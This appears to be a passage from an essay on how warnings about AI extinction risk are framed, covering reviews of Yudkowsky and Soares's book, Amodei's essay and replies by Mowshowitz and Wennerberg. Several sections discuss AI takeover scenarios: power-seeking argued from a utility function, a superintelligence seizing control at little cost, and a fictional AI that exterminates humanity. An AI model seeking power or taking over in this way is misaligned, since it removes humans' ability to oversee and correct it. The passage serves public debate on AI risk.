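Reviewers used religious labels anyway. Currier (2025) quotes the headline of a New York Times profile that called Yudkowsky "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom", and another writer in the same newspaper compared the book to a Scientology manual. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, accused Yudkowsky of confusing fear of a "techno-deity" with an obsession with death. Yudkowsky's history may have invited some of these labels. The book's form may have invited more, since its chapters open with parables and its middle part is a story about an AI called Sable that wipes out humanity. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* dismissed part of the book as "third-rate sci-fi".

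Some people who share the worries in Yudkowsky and Soares's book disliked how it was written. Transformer's *Book Review* called the prose "unbearably smug" and complained that the pair described their policies in the most shocking way possible, by talking about bombing data centers when the threat of force is already implicit in every treaty. Soares might accept part of this criticism, because his advice about courage concerns what people say rather than how they say it, and he acknowledges that arrogance can cause a backlash.

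The book also leaves out most of the older story's promise of paradise. Konstantinou argues in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Yudkowsky and Soares still think a safe superintelligence would eventually be desirable, but play down their transhumanism to build a coalition. This makes the warning sound much less like a religion, but it also lets a critic who knows their earlier writing accuse them of hiding something.

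Other readers addressed the argument rather than its framing, which is the kind of criticism people who give warnings should want. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged the central thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

### Amodei on doomerism

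In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tried a third approach in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls AI a serious danger to civilization, says repeatedly that he may be wrong, and asks for limited rules that governments could tighten if evidence of the danger grows stronger. He first advises readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way".

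Amodei writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least reasonable people drew the most attention, often by posting sensational claims on social media. They used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thinks people could already foresee a backlash that would split opinion along cultural lines and stall policy. By 2025 and 2026, the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. In a footnote, he calls prophecies of salvation as unhelpful as prophecies of doom.

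He attributes the backlash to a combination of religious language, extreme demands and weak evidence, so even if he is right, the religious language might have made little difference. He also names nobody and quotes nothing, which makes his account hard to check.

His own essay contains such language. He opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, describes AI as humanity's "rite of passage", and says that survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul".

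### What caused the backlash

Amodei's account has some support. Critch and Krueger suggested in 2020 that science fiction had discouraged academics from writing about existential risk, and Yann LeCun called AI doomism an apocalyptic religion in 2023, when Amodei says the damage was happening. Modest laws have also done better than ambitious ones. California and New York have passed laws requiring some transparency from large AI companies, and Amodei points out that they exempt any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue. But these laws also required less of companies, so calmer arguments may not be the only reason they passed.

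The reasons opponents of regulation gave are evidence against Soares's view. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that regulation would "set the U.S. behind China", and J.D. Vance as saying that it would "entrench the tech incumbents". Neither quotation mentions religion or science fiction. Politicians may not admit that a warning struck them as cranky, but competition with China would have been a powerful argument however people had talked about AI.

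Near the end of the essay, Amodei himself offers a rival explanation. He writes that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, so even the simplest measures struggle to become policy. American policymakers have largely rejected Anthropic's proposals for chip export controls and what he calls judicious regulation, even though these proposals are sober and far from prophetic. If such proposals fail too, off-putting language can't be the main obstacle.

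People may also have got used to AI. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how people began using it for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world. The backlash was also largely confined to politics. Amodei notes that the public remained very concerned, and polls from early 2026 confirm this.

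Later events weaken his account further. In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September Coxon's blunt warning alarmed Cruz, and Amodei soon urged a slowdown. Plain talk of extinction evidently doesn't always produce a backlash. Money, competition with China and the passage of time together explain the change after 2023 better than vocabulary does, although the vocabulary probably gave opponents an easy way to mock people they already disagreed with.

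### Doom from first principles

Amodei also objects to how some pessimists reason. They argue that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI trained on many tasks will learn to seek power and eventually take it from humans. He says they mistake a vague conceptual argument for "definitive proof". The argument assumes that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models inherit many humanlike personalities from the writing they learn from. He prefers a weaker argument, that AI systems behave in strange ways nobody predicted, that some of this behavior will be persistent and destructive, and that in a very capable system it could threaten everyone.

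Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference. Suppose an AI values paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks:

U = 2p + 3s + 1000c

More resources would let it make more of all three, so it has a reason to acquire them, just as it would if it wanted only paperclips. This answers the point about narrowness but not Amodei's other point, that a model may have learned to behave like a character with scruples instead of maximizing anything.

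Konstantinou adds that wanting to cross the street doesn't compel him to conquer the city, even if conquest would make crossing slightly easier. That is true for a pedestrian because the effort of conquest would far outweigh the gain. A superintelligence that could take over with almost no effort might do so for a small gain, unless it also cared about the people in its way. The disagreement is therefore about how well a system's character holds up as its power grows, which nobody has yet observed in a superintelligence.

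Amodei's version is easier to defend against the comparison with theology because it starts from behavior that researchers have seen and doesn't claim certainty. But it doesn't always sound more sober, since one of his examples is an AI that concludes it is in a video game and must exterminate humanity to win.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, responded to Amodei in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks Amodei's term "quasi-religious" is an insult that lowers the status of anyone more worried than Amodei and protects Amodei from the same insult. He says people who describe the likely physical consequences of a technology are making an argument, and calling it religious or like science fiction doesn't answer it. He also found it "pretty rich" that the complaint came from the head of a company named Anthropic.

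Mowshowitz blames the backlash on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and on people who took their continued survival as proof that the warnings were overblown. He says the industry's own talk is far more religious, and cites Marc Andreessen, who called AI the "Philosopher's Stone". He also concedes that his side made mistakes, including the pause letter and several proposed laws that would have covered AI systems that were too small.

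Mowshowitz is right that calling a warning religious does not refute it. But Amodei was mostly making a claim about how audiences react, and that claim can be accurate even if the label is unfair. Mowshowitz's better point is that when warnings are restrained, "no one hears what you are saying". For example, Amodei puts the possibility that AI will take over the world under "autonomy risks", a phrase that a busy legislator could easily read without alarm.

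### When calm sounds like indifference

Wennerberg made the opposite complaint to Amodei's in November 2026. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", Wennerberg thought it sounded like "a fun little factoid", as if Hubinger were announcing that many of his colleagues play *Magic: The Gathering*. Buck Shlegeris, by contrast, buried his warning under paragraphs of dry qualifiers. Wennerberg argues that most people would be terrified if they believed such a thing, so they doubt that anyone so composed believes it.

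Calm alone doesn't usually make people doubt a warning. A patient will believe a surgeon who calmly says an operation may kill him, partly because everything else she does fits the warning. AI researchers are harder to believe because many work for the companies building what they fear. Hubinger could say that somebody has to do the safety work there, but to an outsider his job and his warning still seem to conflict. Soares made a similar complaint about SB 1047, that a small request made a large fear hard to believe.

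Wennerberg contrasts the researchers with the protesters of Stop AI, whose posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". Some have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates or lived in homeless shelters while campaigning. Nobody doubts their sincerity, but Wennerberg also thinks the cause has driven them a little mad, which is a reason to doubt their judgment.

Climate scientists have had much the same argument. RealClimate, a blog about climate science, describes the view that scientists play down worst cases because they think fear won't motivate the public. People may trust experts less if they later learn that the experts were more frightened than they let on. AI safety faces the same risk. Hendrycks in 2023 and Coxon in 2026 both described insiders who were more worried in private than in public.

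### Which audiences each manner wins and loses

| Manner | Seems to win | Seems to lose | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minimal sentence (2023) | Company heads, well-known people from other fields, researchers afraid of looking like cranks | People who want a policy, people who study present harms, people who find it too weak | Lists of signers |
| The blunt conclusion (the book) | Some newcomers, some national security professionals, some politicians in private | Many reviewers, most people in AI whom Soares approached | Sales, endorsements and a survey at one talk |
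| A qualified case (Amodei) | Readers who want a middle position | More worried allies, and perhaps listeners who mistake calm for indifference | Commentators' impressions |

The evidence is best for the one-sentence statement, because its signers can be compared with those of the pause letter two months earlier. Even that comparison can't separate the effect of wording from that of content, because the letter called on companies to stop, while the statement made no request of them.

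On the blunt approach, Kestin and Soares found that a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* moved newcomers more than people who already knew the arguments, but the audience had chosen to attend. In the message test that made Americans choose between themes, extinction came last. One reader of *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* said the book's blunt title makes people check whether the book is by a crank, and thought strong endorsements were among the quickest ways to reassure them.

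Amodei's manner has the least evidence that it works. It didn't stop President Trump's technology allies from accusing Anthropic of self-interest, a charge that works against sober and fiery speakers alike. According to Mowshowitz, a summary of the essay that got three million views on X presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. He could hardly have held that position without people more alarmed than he was, so he may owe some of his appeal to the people he criticizes.

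Blunt warnings do give existing allies something to cite. Congressman Brad Sherman had been giving speeches about the danger of AI since 2007. At a hearing, he held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and told his colleagues that the title said it all.
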